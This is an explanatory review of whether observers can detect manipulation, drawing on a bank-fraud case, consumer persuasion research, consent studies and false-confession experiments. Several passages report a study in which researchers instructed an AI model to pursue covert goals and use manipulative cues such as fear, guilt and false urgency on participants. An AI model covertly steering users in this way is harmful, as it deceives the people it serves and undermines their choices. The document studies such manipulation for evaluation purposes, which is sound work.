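# Can observers tell, as it happens, that another person is being manipulated?

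## What counts as detecting manipulation, and how is it measured?

Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving reasons that a person can weigh. One person, the manipulator, exerts this influence on another, the target. Often a third party, the observer, sees some or all of their interaction. Observers include bank cashiers, relatives, police officers, doctors and, now, people who read conversations between users and AI systems. Their judgement matters because the target may not know that anything is wrong, and so may not raise the alarm.

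In March 2018 Fiona Philipp, a music teacher, went with her husband, Dr Philipp, to two Barclays branches in Bristol and sent £700,000 abroad in two payments. According to Judge Russen (2021) in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, a man on the telephone had convinced the couple that he worked for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, and that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts" while he investigated a fraud. He coached them in what to say. At one branch Dr Philipp volunteered to the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving company before. At the other, the fraudster listened in through an open line on Dr Philipp's mobile phone. The bank's payments team checked both payments with Mrs Philipp by telephone, and each time she confirmed she wanted to go ahead.

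Other observers judged the situation correctly. A detective called at the house before the money had left the couple's investments and told them she believed they were victims of fraud, but they declined to discuss it. After the two payments, a close friend told Dr Philipp that it was a scam. Another friend, who had known him for 33 years, was disturbed by an anger he had never seen in him before. The couple accepted the truth only on the detective's third visit. Mrs Philipp sued the bank and lost on the main point. In *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)*, the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays did not owe her the duty she alleged. That legal question is separate from whether the cashiers could have recognised what was happening, and the two sides never agreed even on what the cashiers had asked.

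### Manipulation and its neighbours

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means offering facts and reasons openly. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add that such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the target's own scrutiny. Coercion restricts the target's options by force or threat, so the target usually knows what is happening. Deception, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation, causes a false belief, as the fraudster's story about a secret investigation does. But manipulation does not require lies, since a guilt trip may rest entirely on true facts.

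The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Ordinary people also have trouble telling them apart. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK to rate 40 techniques while imagining that someone was using each one on them. Eighteen techniques fell into a group the researchers labelled persuasion and 12 into a group they labelled manipulative-coercive. The other 10, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, did not clearly fit either group.

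More surprisingly, being friendly and helpful scored 5.06 for covertness on a seven-point scale, while making threats scored 1.71. Most theories instead treat persuasion as open and manipulation as hidden. A likely reason for the ratings is that people can be friendly for almost any purpose, whereas the purpose of a threat is obvious. The raters judged techniques out of context and as potential targets, so their answers don't directly measure observers' skill. They do suggest that someone who listens for harsh words will miss the warm opening weeks of a romance scam.

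Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, reviews the main accounts, and each implies that an observer should look for something different.

One account equates manipulation with hidden influence, where the target is unaware of either the influence itself or the intention behind it. An observer who takes this view has to know enough about the manipulator to compare what they show with what they want. The Barclays cashiers did not know that a manipulator was involved. The account also leaves out open tactics that people commonly call manipulative, such as nagging and peer pressure.

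If manipulation instead means bypassing reason, the evidence is in the target's thinking. A strict reading of this definition covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, while a loose one includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for an interview. Visible reasoning also doesn't rule out manipulation. Dr Philipp did test the story by looking up the telephone number of the National Crime Agency, but he then received a call that appeared to come from it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a harder case, devised by the philosopher Moti Gorin. James stands to inherit from Jacques and knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if God did not exist. Hoping that Jacques will take his own life, James gives him rational arguments against God's existence. Jacques accepts them and takes his own life. An observer who checked only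 the quality of the arguments would have found nothing wrong.

Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. To recognize that someone is playing on a weakness, an observer needs to know the target. A remark that means little to most people may be aimed at one person's loneliness or fear of debt. The target's sister is better placed to see that than a cashier, but she may never have met the manipulator.

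### Four different judgements

"Detecting manipulation" covers at least four tasks: noticing a tactic, inferring a hidden aim, judging that the target's choice is no longer their own, and predicting harm. An observer can do well at one and badly at the others.

Noticing a tactic is the closest to plain observation. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India either talk with an AI model about public policy, finance or health, or read static cards on the same subject. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In others, they gave it a covert goal without asking for such cues, and told it not to deceive. A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had asked for manipulation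 and in 8.8% when they had not.

However, participants' beliefs and actions often changed about as much in either condition. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, and disparaging an out-group with more. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, but they give little support to the idea that an observer can tell how much someone has been influenced by counting the tactics used.

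Inferring a hidden aim is harder, and some researchers consider such an aim central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Every conversation behind the 8.8% figure had a covert goal, yet more than nine in ten responses contained none of the listed cues. Each conversation ran to at least five exchanges, so someone reading all of it would have had several chances to spot a cue. But a cue shows only that someone is applying pressure and doesn't reveal their aim.

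Whether the target's choice is still their own is partly a philosophical question. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves the target to make the choice and so does not undermine autonomy. Her critics reply that people who act on false information are less able to pursue the ends they have chosen. Courts have their own tests for undue influence, meaning pressure or abuse of trust that makes a gift, contract or will not truly the person's own decision. For a cashier the difficulty is more practical. Barclays' checklist for large payments included asking customers to confirm that they were certain and that nobody had pressured them. Mrs Philipp was certain, so her answer would have been sincere but would not have helped the cashier tell whether she was being manipulated.

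Whether manipulation causes harm is a separate question, because it sometimes benefits its target. In an example from the older Stanford entry, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. An observer could correctly identify this as manipulation but wrongly expect harm. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, the wrong that the attempt itself does to a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The distinction matters legally because the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so anyone applying that rule has to predict the outcome as well as examine what was said.

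### Judging at the time and judging afterwards

A warning helps only if it comes early enough. According to the bank, Mrs Philipp's £400,000 left on the afternoon of 12 March and her £300,000 on the afternoon of the 13th. A warning that convinced the couple on the morning of the 12th could have saved both sums, but by the 14th it would probably have been too late to save either. A tip from another police force on 16 March led the bank to block the account, in time to stop a third payment of £250,000.

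Opinions formed later are weaker evidence about what anyone could have seen. In a report put forward by Mrs Philipp's side, a banking expert wrote that a competent bank should have identified the payments as highly suspicious. He may be right, but he already knew they were fraudulent, so hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was foreseeable, is hard to rule out. The cashiers' recollections have a similar problem. One was completely confident that she had asked what the payment was for, but could not remember the customer's answer. In a fair test, observers see only what was available at a given moment and record their answers before learning the outcome.

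Scoring that answer requires ground truth, an independent fact about whether manipulation took place, and such facts are scarce. Manipulators seldom explain themselves, and targets are poor witnesses while the influence lasts. On 13 March Mrs Philipp would have told any researcher that she was helping the authorities, but by the end of the month she was complaining to her bank as a victim of fraud. Cases that never come to light are counted as innocent, which distorts the counts of both manipulated and innocent cases.

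Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a covert goal themselves. Akbulut and colleagues wrote one into the model's instructions, so they knew which conversations had it. But such experiments are less realistic because research ethics forbids inflicting real harm. The investment funds and food supplements in the study were fictitious, and participants staked small bonuses. Knowing that the model had a covert goal also doesn't establish whether any participant's choice stopped being their own.

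When researchers cannot establish by design whether manipulation occurred, they often rely on labels from human raters. To check their automatic judge, Akbulut and colleagues collected thousands of annotations from crowd-workers, experts and their own team on 499 of the model's responses. Such labels measure how closely one observer agrees with others, who may all miss the same things. Muir and colleagues did not score their raters and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

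### Scoring an observer

Given ground truth, two numbers describe an observer's performance. The hit rate is the share of manipulation cases the observer identifies, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases the observer mistakes for manipulation. Either number alone can mislead, because someone who sees manipulation everywhere has a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%. This is an extreme response bias, a tendency to give one answer more often than the other regardless of the evidence. The detective and the two friends were right about the Philipps, but a confirmed fraud can only produce hits and misses, not false alarms. We would also need to know how often they had suspected honest people to tell whether they were perceptive or merely suspicious.

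A cautious observer might have a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and a suspicious one rates of 90% and 30%. Signal detection theory, the usual method for separating sensitivity from bias, converts each rate into a position on the normal curve and subtracts the false alarm position from the hit position. The result is about 2.1 for the cautious observer and 1.8 for the suspicious one. The suspicious observer is therefore slightly worse at telling manipulation from its absence, and catches more cases only by raising the alarm more readily.

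The value of an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of all the cases an observer sees that involve manipulation. Suppose the cautious observer watches 1,000 interactions, 20 of them manipulative.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The observer raises 114 alarms and is right in 16 of them, or about 14%. The general formula, with *p* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, is:

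share of alarms that are right = *pH* ÷ (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

If half of the 1,000 interactions were manipulative, 400 of the same observer's 450 alarms would be correct, or 89%. An experiment with equal numbers of manipulative and innocent cases will therefore make alarms look far more reliable than they would be at a bank counter. Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. The observer in the table is right 89.8% of the time, but one who never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time while missing every case of manipulation.

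Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would improve the reliability of an observer's alarms more than catching every true case would. With a perfect hit rate and the same 10% false alarm rate, only 17% of alarms would be correct. With the hit rate still at 80% but a false alarm rate of 1%, 62% would be correct. Even the original observer's alarm raises the chance of manipulation from 2% to 14%. That is enough reason for a cashier to ask another question, which takes a minute of the customer's time. It is a much weaker reason to freeze the account, because six times out of seven the customer is not being manipulated.

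## Do observers see influence that the target misses?

The detective and the two friends recognised a fraud that the Philipps could not see. Observers may see more than targets because nobody is flattering, frightening or hurrying them. Research on shoppers partly supports this, since observers sometimes suspect a salesperson whom the customer trusts. But research on obedience and consent suggests that people who are not under pressure tend to underestimate how hard it is for someone else to refuse.

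### Suspecting a salesperson

The shopping research starts from a theory about the targets of advertising and selling, proposed in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994). According to the theory, people learn over time what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and they use this knowledge, along with what they know about the subject and the persuader, to cope with later attempts. A customer buying a camera might know something about lenses, know that the assistant earns commission, and know that shops often show an expensive model first so that the next one seems cheap. Once the customer recognises a tactic, the same behaviour takes on a new meaning, so that an assistant's remark that they grew up in the same town sounds like part of the sale instead of small talk.

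In the model, people's beliefs about persuasion count as persuasion knowledge even if they are wrong. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. For example, a customer who mistakes real small talk for a tactic is still using persuasion knowledge.

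People also have to bring this knowledge to mind at the right moment. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argued that working out a hidden motive takes mental effort that a customer may not be able to spare, because the customer has to listen, reply, look at the goods and decide, while an observer only has to watch. They predicted that observers would be more suspicious than targets when the salesperson's motive was hard to see, and that the two would agree when it was obvious. Several experiments supported both predictions.

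Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes research that varied how obvious a salesperson's motive was by changing when the salesperson flattered the customer. When the flattery came before the purchase, its likely purpose was plain, and both targets and observers were sceptical. When it came after the purchase, targets rated the salesperson as more sincere than observers did. Suspicious thoughts and inferences about persuasive intent statistically accounted for this gap.

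Campbell and Kirmani also changed what participants had in mind beforehand. Prompting people to think about persuasion motives, in a way unrelated to the sale, made busy targets more suspicious. Thinking about tactics in general did not arouse suspicion in the same way. Even observers with attention to spare failed to use their persuasion knowledge when they had been prompted to think about something unrelated to persuasion. The observers' advantage therefore seems to depend on having both spare attention and a possible motive in mind, and a real observer may have neither. For example, a cashier with a long queue may be as busy as the customer, or as a user too absorbed in a conversation with an AI system to notice that it is steering them.

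Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) proposed that people first identify what someone is doing, then infer a trait from it, and finally correct the inference for the situation. Distraction, they argued, disrupts the correction more easily than the earlier steps. In one experiment, participants watched a person behave anxiously in a situation that would make most people anxious. In another, they listened to a man read a political speech that he had not been free to write as he chose. Participants allowed for the situation only if they had no second mental task.

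Gilbert and Osborne (1989), in *Thinking Backward*, found that people who had been busy could later correct some of their mistaken impressions. The Philipps had little chance to do so at the branch, while the fraudster listened on an open line.

### Accuracy or only suspicion?

Campbell and Kirmani's observers were more suspicious than the targets, but their sincerity ratings can't be checked for accuracy without knowing what the salesperson intended. A compliment after a sale might be sincere, or it might be meant to prevent a return or bring the customer back.

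Main (2004), in *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, treated strong distrust of a compliment after the purchase as unwarranted and called it a "sinister attribution error". So Main would say that a suspicious person was mistaken in the same condition in which Campbell and Kirmani's observers looked more perceptive than the targets.

Main also found that targets of flattery can be suspicious even when they have a real purchase to think about. People who read scenarios reacted more negatively to flattery after a purchase than Main thought the situation justified. In a field experiment, real shoppers distinguished even less between flattery before and after a purchase, and responded mainly to whether they had been flattered at all. UBC News, describing the later journal article by Main, Darke and Dahl, reports that 102 students bought sunglasses at a campus kiosk from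 clerks who complimented them before or after the sale. Perhaps distrust of flattering sales staff has become so habitual that it takes little effort.

Observers can also be suspicious for poor reasons. PsyPost's *The price of envy* describes research in which people observed a salesperson flattering someone else. Their gut reactions to the salesperson were as negative when the flattery seemed sincere as when they had good reason to think it insincere. The researchers traced this to envy, which was stronger when the flattered person was a student at the observer's own university. According to Nanyang Technological University's *Flattery will get you everything*, participants gave these reactions under time pressure, and envy could make them more likely to buy something themselves. An envious observer might correctly suspect a dishonest salesperson, but would suspect an honest one just as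 quickly.

Knowledge of selling may matter more than watching from outside. In *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*, Main, Guo and White compared customers who had worked in sales with customers who had not. Those with sales experience responded more accurately when the cues suggested that the seller had little ulterior motive. The others reacted much the same whether the cues suggested a weak motive or a strong one. Both groups were customers, so the experienced group was no more distant from the sale, but it was more likely to see the sale from the seller's side.

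To separate accuracy from suspicion, researchers need to include some tactics that work and some that don't. Khon, Johnson and Hang (2021) did this in *Lay Theories of Manipulation* with short descriptions of marketing tactics, usually six valid and two dubious. Participants rated how common or how effective each tactic was. Across studies of 1,333 people, those with a stronger drive to make sense of the world believed more in both the valid tactics (coefficient 0.48) and the dubious ones (0.41). In signal detection terms, this looks like response bias, because hits and false alarms rise together.

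Ability had a different effect. In the final study, participants took either a test of reading mental states from photographs of eyes or a test of abstract reasoning. On both tests, high scorers believed less in the dubious tactics, but not significantly less in the valid ones. These effects were barely statistically significant, and participants judged tactics in general rather than watching anyone use them. Still, the results distinguish observers who can tell when manipulation is unlikely from those who look for it everywhere, though both might seem equally alert.

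In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named a related tendency the "third-person effect", which is people's expectation that persuasive messages will influence others more than themselves. It could make an observer quick to worry about a friend, but it does not show that the worry is justified. If most people think they are harder to influence than the average person, they are mistaken, and may be underrating the influence on themselves, overrating the influence on others, or both.

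To test the difference, Khon and colleagues asked some participants how a tactic would affect them and the rest how it would affect other consumers. Only people with a weak drive to make sense of the world rated themselves as less susceptible. A later version of *Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from marketers to politicians. It starts from evidence that persuasion is very hard, which suggests that many people overestimate how much persuaders can influence anyone.

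### Underrating the pressure to comply

Observers who see someone go along with a demand tend to read the behaviour as a sign of what the person wants or believes, even when they know the person had little choice. Psychologists call this mistake correspondence bias. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba. They told some students that the writer had chosen which side to take and others that someone had assigned it. The students then estimated the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

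| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Someone assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If the students had treated an assigned essay as uninformative, the two averages in the bottom row would have been about equal, but half of the difference remained. Some of it may be reasonable, since an assigned essay can still reveal something about its writer's views if the writer argues with unusual conviction. But the researchers had told the students about the constraint, an advantage that observers of manipulation often lack.

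People who watch pressure being applied can still underestimate its effect. In Stanley Milgram's original obedience experiment, a researcher told volunteers to give another man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 26 of the 40 continued to the maximum. In *Why Did He Do It?* (1979), Günter Bierbrauer showed people a re-enactment of one volunteer who had obeyed to the end. They underestimated how many others would obey, which suggests that they attributed this man's behaviour to his character more than to his situation. However, the scene was acted, and estimating how many people would obey is not quite the same as judging how much pressure one man felt.

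Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, compared people who faced a request with people who only imagined it. An undergraduate experimenter in ordinary clothes asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over, to be taken out of the room "to check for some things". All but three agreed. Another 100 students read about the request in the same laboratory. Of these, 27.6% said they would hand over their phone, and 14.1% said that a reasonable person would.

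The second group, whom Sommers and Bohns call forecasters, never watched anyone comply. An observer in the room would have seen whether the person complied, so the forecasters' very large error in predicting compliance is weak evidence of how well a live observer would do. Ratings of how free people felt to refuse are more relevant. On a seven-point scale, those who had faced the request averaged 3.3, while forecasters' estimates for a reasonable person averaged 4.1. This gap is statistically clear but much smaller. People who had just given up their phones may also have reported feeling less free partly to excuse what they had done.

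A live observer might have seen little to correct the mistake. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 of the 103 students handed over their phones without hesitation, and only two voiced unease, scepticism or an objection. An observer might reasonably have thought that the students did not mind.

In a second study, the experimenter told half of the participants that they could refuse without affecting their payment. Compliance was 90.4% without this notice and 83.0% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of those who heard the notice understood that they could refuse without penalty, so ignorance of their rights does not explain why they complied. Forecasters and people who faced the request also had similar beliefs about the consequences of refusing. Sommers and Bohns think forecasters overlook how awkward it is to refuse. Refusing a direct request implies that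 the other person is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper, and that awkwardness is hard to feel while reading a questionnaire.

Having faced the request narrowed the gap between predicted and actual compliance but didn't close it. In the second study, about 87% of the people who faced the request complied, but only 75% of them thought a reasonable person would, compared with 33% of forecasters. The two studies also conflicted on whether people see others as easier to influence than themselves. Forecasters in the first study thought a reasonable person would be less likely to comply than they would, while those in the second thought a reasonable person would be more likely to.

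The underestimation itself has held up well. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) found that 27% of forecasters said they would permit a search, while 92% of people who were asked complied. The gap also appeared with bag searches, in a more representative sample, and when the researchers paid for accurate predictions.

People also underestimated how often motorists agreed to searches in real police stops. In their earlier paper, Sommers and Bohns used figures from the Los Angeles police, who recorded that 16,225 of 16,228 motorists had agreed to a search over six months in 2006. Online participants, who could earn a dollar for an accurate guess, estimated on average that 65% had agreed. They too had read only a brief description and had not seen a stop.

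Judges hear far more evidence about a search than these participants did, but only afterwards. Sommers and Bohns cite reviews of court rulings which found that judges focused on how the police behaved, such as whether officers spoke in a conversational tone or drew their weapons, and rarely gave weight to the characteristics of the person who consented. This focus makes an officer's politeness look like evidence that the person consented freely. The same problem can arise when observers judge whether a suspect confessed freely.

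Observers may be especially likely to overlook pressure when it comes as an offer. In *Asymmetrical attributions*, a series of experiments with written scenarios, readers held a teaching assistant more responsible for complying to gain a reward than for complying to avoid something unpleasant. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how many people the readers expected to comply. Observers may therefore see a target as a willing participant, rather than a victim, when the manipulator offers affection or profit instead of making a threat.

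### Reading a motive and judging pressure

The two bodies of evidence would be consistent if observers were better than targets at reading the manipulator's motive but worse at recognising the pressure on the target. An observer may have more attention free to work out a motive, but judging pressure takes some sense of what it is like to be in the target's position. A friend might see at once what a fraudster wants and still wonder why the victim didn't simply hang up. The friend might then do too little about the scam, assuming that anyone who wanted to refuse would do so.

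This explanation is plausible, but its claim about pressure is better supported than its claim about motives. Sommers and Bohns could compare predictions with what people did, although their forecasters were imagining the scene. The claim about motives rests largely on observers' greater suspicion, which appeared only when the motive was hard to see. None of these experiments had the same observers judge both the motive and the pressure in one encounter.

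The division is also less neat than it sounds. Undistracted participants in the experiments by Gilbert and colleagues took constraints into account, and Jones and Harris's readers discounted about half of what an assigned essay seemed to reveal about its writer. Spare attention seems to help observers allow for pressure too, but it isn't enough for them to know how large the correction should be.

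The type of influence may also explain why the findings differ. The studies that found observers too suspicious mostly tested flattery and marketing tricks, while many of those that found them not concerned enough involved a direct request or instruction. People may overestimate how well clever techniques work and underestimate how hard it is to refuse someone in person. If so, an observer could worry too much about a subliminal advertisement and too little about a polite visitor who keeps asking for money. The existing experiments cannot separate this explanation from the one about motive and pressure, and both may be partly right.

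Observers' judgments are harder to check when the target doesn't notice the influence. Sommers and Bohns could use the target's own report as a standard because people who felt awkward about refusing knew it. But Mrs Philipp was sincerely certain about her payments, so an observer who thought she was acting freely would have agreed with her report and still missed the effect of the fraudster's story.

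A better experiment would give some speakers a covert goal, as Akbulut and colleagues did with their AI model, and have observers watch the conversations live. Observers would say what each speaker wanted and how much the speaker was changing the target's choice. Researchers could check the first answer against the speakers' instructions. To check the second, they would need to randomly assign targets to speakers with and without a covert goal and compare the targets' choices.

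## Can people watching an interrogation recognise pressure and false confessions?

Independent evidence, such as a DNA match to another person, sometimes proves later that a confession to police was false. The shopping and consent experiments had no such check. In 1989 five teenagers confessed to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park, four of them on video. They soon took their confessions back, but juries convicted them. Thirteen years later an imprisoned rapist, Matias Reyes, confessed that he had acted alone, and DNA tests supported his account.

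Detectives, prosecutors and jurors all believed the teenagers' confessions. They could have noticed that the accounts were untrue, or that the interrogations had put enough pressure on the boys to make an innocent person confess. Most experiments test only one of these judgements.

### Judging whether a speaker is honest

When people watch or listen to someone and say whether that person is lying, they are right about 54% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo published that figure in 2006 after pooling many earlier studies. In their 2025 review of interrogation research, *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, Kassin, Cleary and colleagues add that many of the signs investigators learn to look for, such as shifts in posture or eye contact, do not reliably separate liars from honest people.

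Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains part of this weakness with truth-default theory. People normally assume others are being honest without considering that they might be lying. They begin to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a statement that contradicts what they already know. This assumption is usually right because most statements are honest, but it makes people better at recognising truths than lies.

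People seldom doubt a confession, because they find it hard to imagine why anyone would lie in order to go to prison. Levine and colleagues found in 2010 that observers were far more likely to believe a suspect's admission than a denial.

### How an innocent person comes to confess

The Reid technique, which John Reid developed in the 1940s, is the most influential method of interrogation in the United States. The investigator first interviews the suspect and decides, partly from demeanour, whether the suspect is lying. An investigator who thinks so then makes an accusation, rejects every denial and tries to make confessing feel less stressful than continuing to deny guilt. An innocent person who seems nervous may therefore face an investigator who is already convinced of their guilt.

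Investigators usually question the suspect alone in a small, bare room. Most sessions last between 30 minutes and two hours. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo studied 125 proven false confessions and found how long 47 of the interrogations lasted. The average was 16.3 hours, including breaks. Long isolation deprives suspects of support and often of sleep, so getting out of the room can matter more to them than a prison sentence that still seems remote.

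American police may also lie about the evidence. Marty Tankleff, aged 17, found his parents lying in pools of blood. After hours of accusations, a detective told him that his father had regained consciousness and named him as the attacker. His father was still in a coma. Tankleff confessed, and it took 18 years to clear him. Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested the same tactic on a small scale by accusing innocent students of crashing a computer. Of the students who were only accused, 48% signed a confession, compared with 94% when an accomplice of the researchers also said she had seen the student press the forbidden key.

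A gentler tactic is to minimise the offence, for example by suggesting that the victim provoked it. The detective does not promise leniency, but the suspect may infer it. Kassin and Karlyn McNall gave people different versions of a transcript from a real murder interrogation. Readers expected a lighter sentence when the detective blamed the victim than when he did not, as if he had explicitly promised leniency.

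Being innocent can put a suspect at risk. In a mock-crime experiment, 81% of innocent participants signed away their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants explained that they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

Some innocent suspects confess just to end the interrogation, knowing they are innocent. Others begin to doubt their memory. In 1973 Peter Reilly, aged 18, found his mother dead. Police questioned him for hours, then told him that he had failed a lie-detector test. "Well, it really looks like I did it," he said, and he later described a false memory of cutting her throat. Like Mrs Philipp at the bank, he was not lying, so even a perfect lie detector would not have shown that anyone had manipulated him.

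### Telling true confessions from false ones

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I’d Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, tested whether students and police could recognise a false confession. They paid male inmates at a Massachusetts prison $20 each to confess twice on video. Each man confessed to the crime he was in prison for and to a crime another inmate had committed, which he knew only from a one- or two-sentence description. After each account, an interviewer asked the same ten questions, such as whether the man had planned the crime and whether anyone had seen him.

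The final tape showed ten men, five giving true confessions and five giving false confessions to the same five crimes. The confessions averaged a little under five minutes. The researchers played the tape to 61 psychology students and 57 investigators from Florida and Texas, some of whom heard only the sound. The investigators averaged almost 11 years in law enforcement, and 58% had special training in interviewing, interrogation and detecting deception. After each confession, participants said whether the man was guilty or innocent and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

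Overall, 53.9% of the judgements were correct, which was not significantly better than guessing. Students were right 58.8% of the time and investigators 48.3%.

| | Students, video | Students, audio | Investigators, video | Investigators, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 53.4% | 64.1% | 42.1% | 54.5% |
| True confessions believed | 55.9% | 70.0% | 57.9% | 69.7% |
| False confessions believed | 50.3% | 41.9% | 73.6% | 60.7% |
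| Confidence (1 to 10) | 6.18 | 6.25 | 7.65 | 7.06 |

Only the students who listened without watching did better than chance. Both groups were more accurate from audio alone, perhaps because the video drew their attention to gaze and posture, which reveal little about honesty.

The investigators' main error was believing false confessions. They believed 67.1% of them, compared with the students' 46.1%, but the two groups accepted true confessions about equally often. Earlier research had found that police tend to disbelieve suspects who deny a crime. Together, these findings fit a bias towards guilt better than a general suspicion of lying, which would lead police to reject confessions too. Investigators with more experience were also less accurate, although that is only a correlation within a group of 57.

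More confident participants were slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of −0.23 between confidence and accuracy across all participants. Investigators averaged 7.35 on the confidence scale and students 6.21, even though the students were right more often.

Half of the confessions in the video were false, probably a far higher share than police see at work. Investigators may therefore have scored worse because they expected most confessions to be true, which is reasonable in their job. To check this, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick told another 20 investigators and 21 students that half of the confessions were false, then showed them the video.

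The instruction removed most of the investigators' bias towards believing confessions. They believed 51.5% of them, down from 65.4% in the first experiment. But they judged only 48.5% correctly, still no better than guessing, and were still more confident than the students (7.03 to 5.74). With only 41 people, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

Honts, Kassin and Craig (2013), in *‘I'd know a false confession if I saw one’*, repeated the test with confessions from 20 boys aged 17 and 18 in juvenile prisons in Idaho. They thought young offenders might be less sophisticated liars and so easier to catch. The 259 students who read transcripts were right in 48.9% of their judgements. At another university, 142 students who watched or listened to a different set of confessions were right in 56.8%, slightly better than chance.

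The transcripts contained at least one usable clue, because the boys spoke about 441 words on average when telling the truth and 304 when inventing a crime. Readers still could not tell true confessions from invented ones. Sound alone was no better than video this time. Accuracy, calculated from the counts that Honts and colleagues published, was 58.0% for video and 55.1% for audio. That difference is too small to be meaningful, so the audio advantage in the earlier study may not be general. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy among the readers and only very weakly related among those who watched or listened.

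These experiments test whether observers recognise a false statement, but not whether they recognise pressure, because nobody pressured the prisoners, who made up their false confessions on request. The tapes and transcripts contained no interrogation in which an observer could have noticed a lie about evidence or an implied promise.

It is also unclear whether false confessions in real cases are easier or harder to recognise than the prisoners'. The prisoners may have been unusually practised liars with little at stake, and some may have borrowed details from their own lives. But they improvised within minutes, while a real suspect may have rehearsed the story for hours with detectives who knew what had happened.

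### Noticing pressure and still believing the confession

People notice pressure when it is blatant. In *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, Kassin and Sukel (1997) gave mock jurors one of three versions of a murder trial. In one, the defendant confessed as soon as police questioned him. In another, he confessed after a detective interrogated him aggressively and displayed a gun. In the third, he did not confess.

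Jurors who read about the gun called the confession involuntary and said it had not affected their decision. Yet they convicted more often than jurors who read about no confession, even when instructed to disregard a coerced confession. So they recognised the pressure but did not realise that the confession still influenced their decision.

Judges can make the same mistake. When Brian Wallace and Kassin gave 132 experienced judges a case summary in 2012, most of those who read about a high-pressure interrogation said that the confession was coerced and should not have been admitted as evidence. The confession still increased the number of guilty verdicts.

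In 2024, Mindthoff, Ferreira and Meissner pooled 83 samples totalling almost 25,000 mock jurors. Compared with no confession, an uncoerced confession raised convictions by 0.70 standard deviations and a coerced one by 0.34. Jurors therefore seem to discount a coerced confession by about half, much as Jones and Harris's readers discounted an essay whose writer had been assigned a side. Some remaining influence isn't necessarily irrational, because guilty people also confess under pressure. But jurors who say a confession had no effect on them are mistaken.

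People may not recognise quieter pressure or see why it might be dangerous. Laura Fallon and Brent Snook found in 2021 that people who read about minimisation took the detective to be hinting at leniency for the suspect, yet considered the tactic respectful, ethical and harmless.

Observers also overestimate how free suspects feel to leave. Fabiana Alceste and colleagues found in 2018 that people watching an encounter often thought suspects were free to leave when the suspects themselves did not feel free. In a later study with written scenarios, police and judges saw the suspect as freer than laypeople and social psychologists did. Professional experience with interrogation may therefore make it seem more ordinary without helping people judge it.

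### What the observer gets to see

Davis and Leo (2012), in *To Walk in Their Shoes*, list four kinds of fact that an observer needs to judge a confession: the other evidence in the case, the suspect's condition and vulnerabilities, what happened during the interrogation, and what the confession contains. Jurors often have only some of these facts. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied 40 proven false confessions and found that police had not recorded any of the interrogations in full. They had recorded parts of 23, and in the rest usually only the final statement.

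Written reports are a poor substitute for transcripts of an interrogation. In an experiment that Kassin and others published in 2017, experienced officers interrogated innocent people about a staged crime and then wrote reports, not knowing that the researchers had recorded the sessions. The reports left out many of the officers' tactics. People who read a report instead of a transcript saw less coercion and were more likely to think an innocent suspect was guilty.

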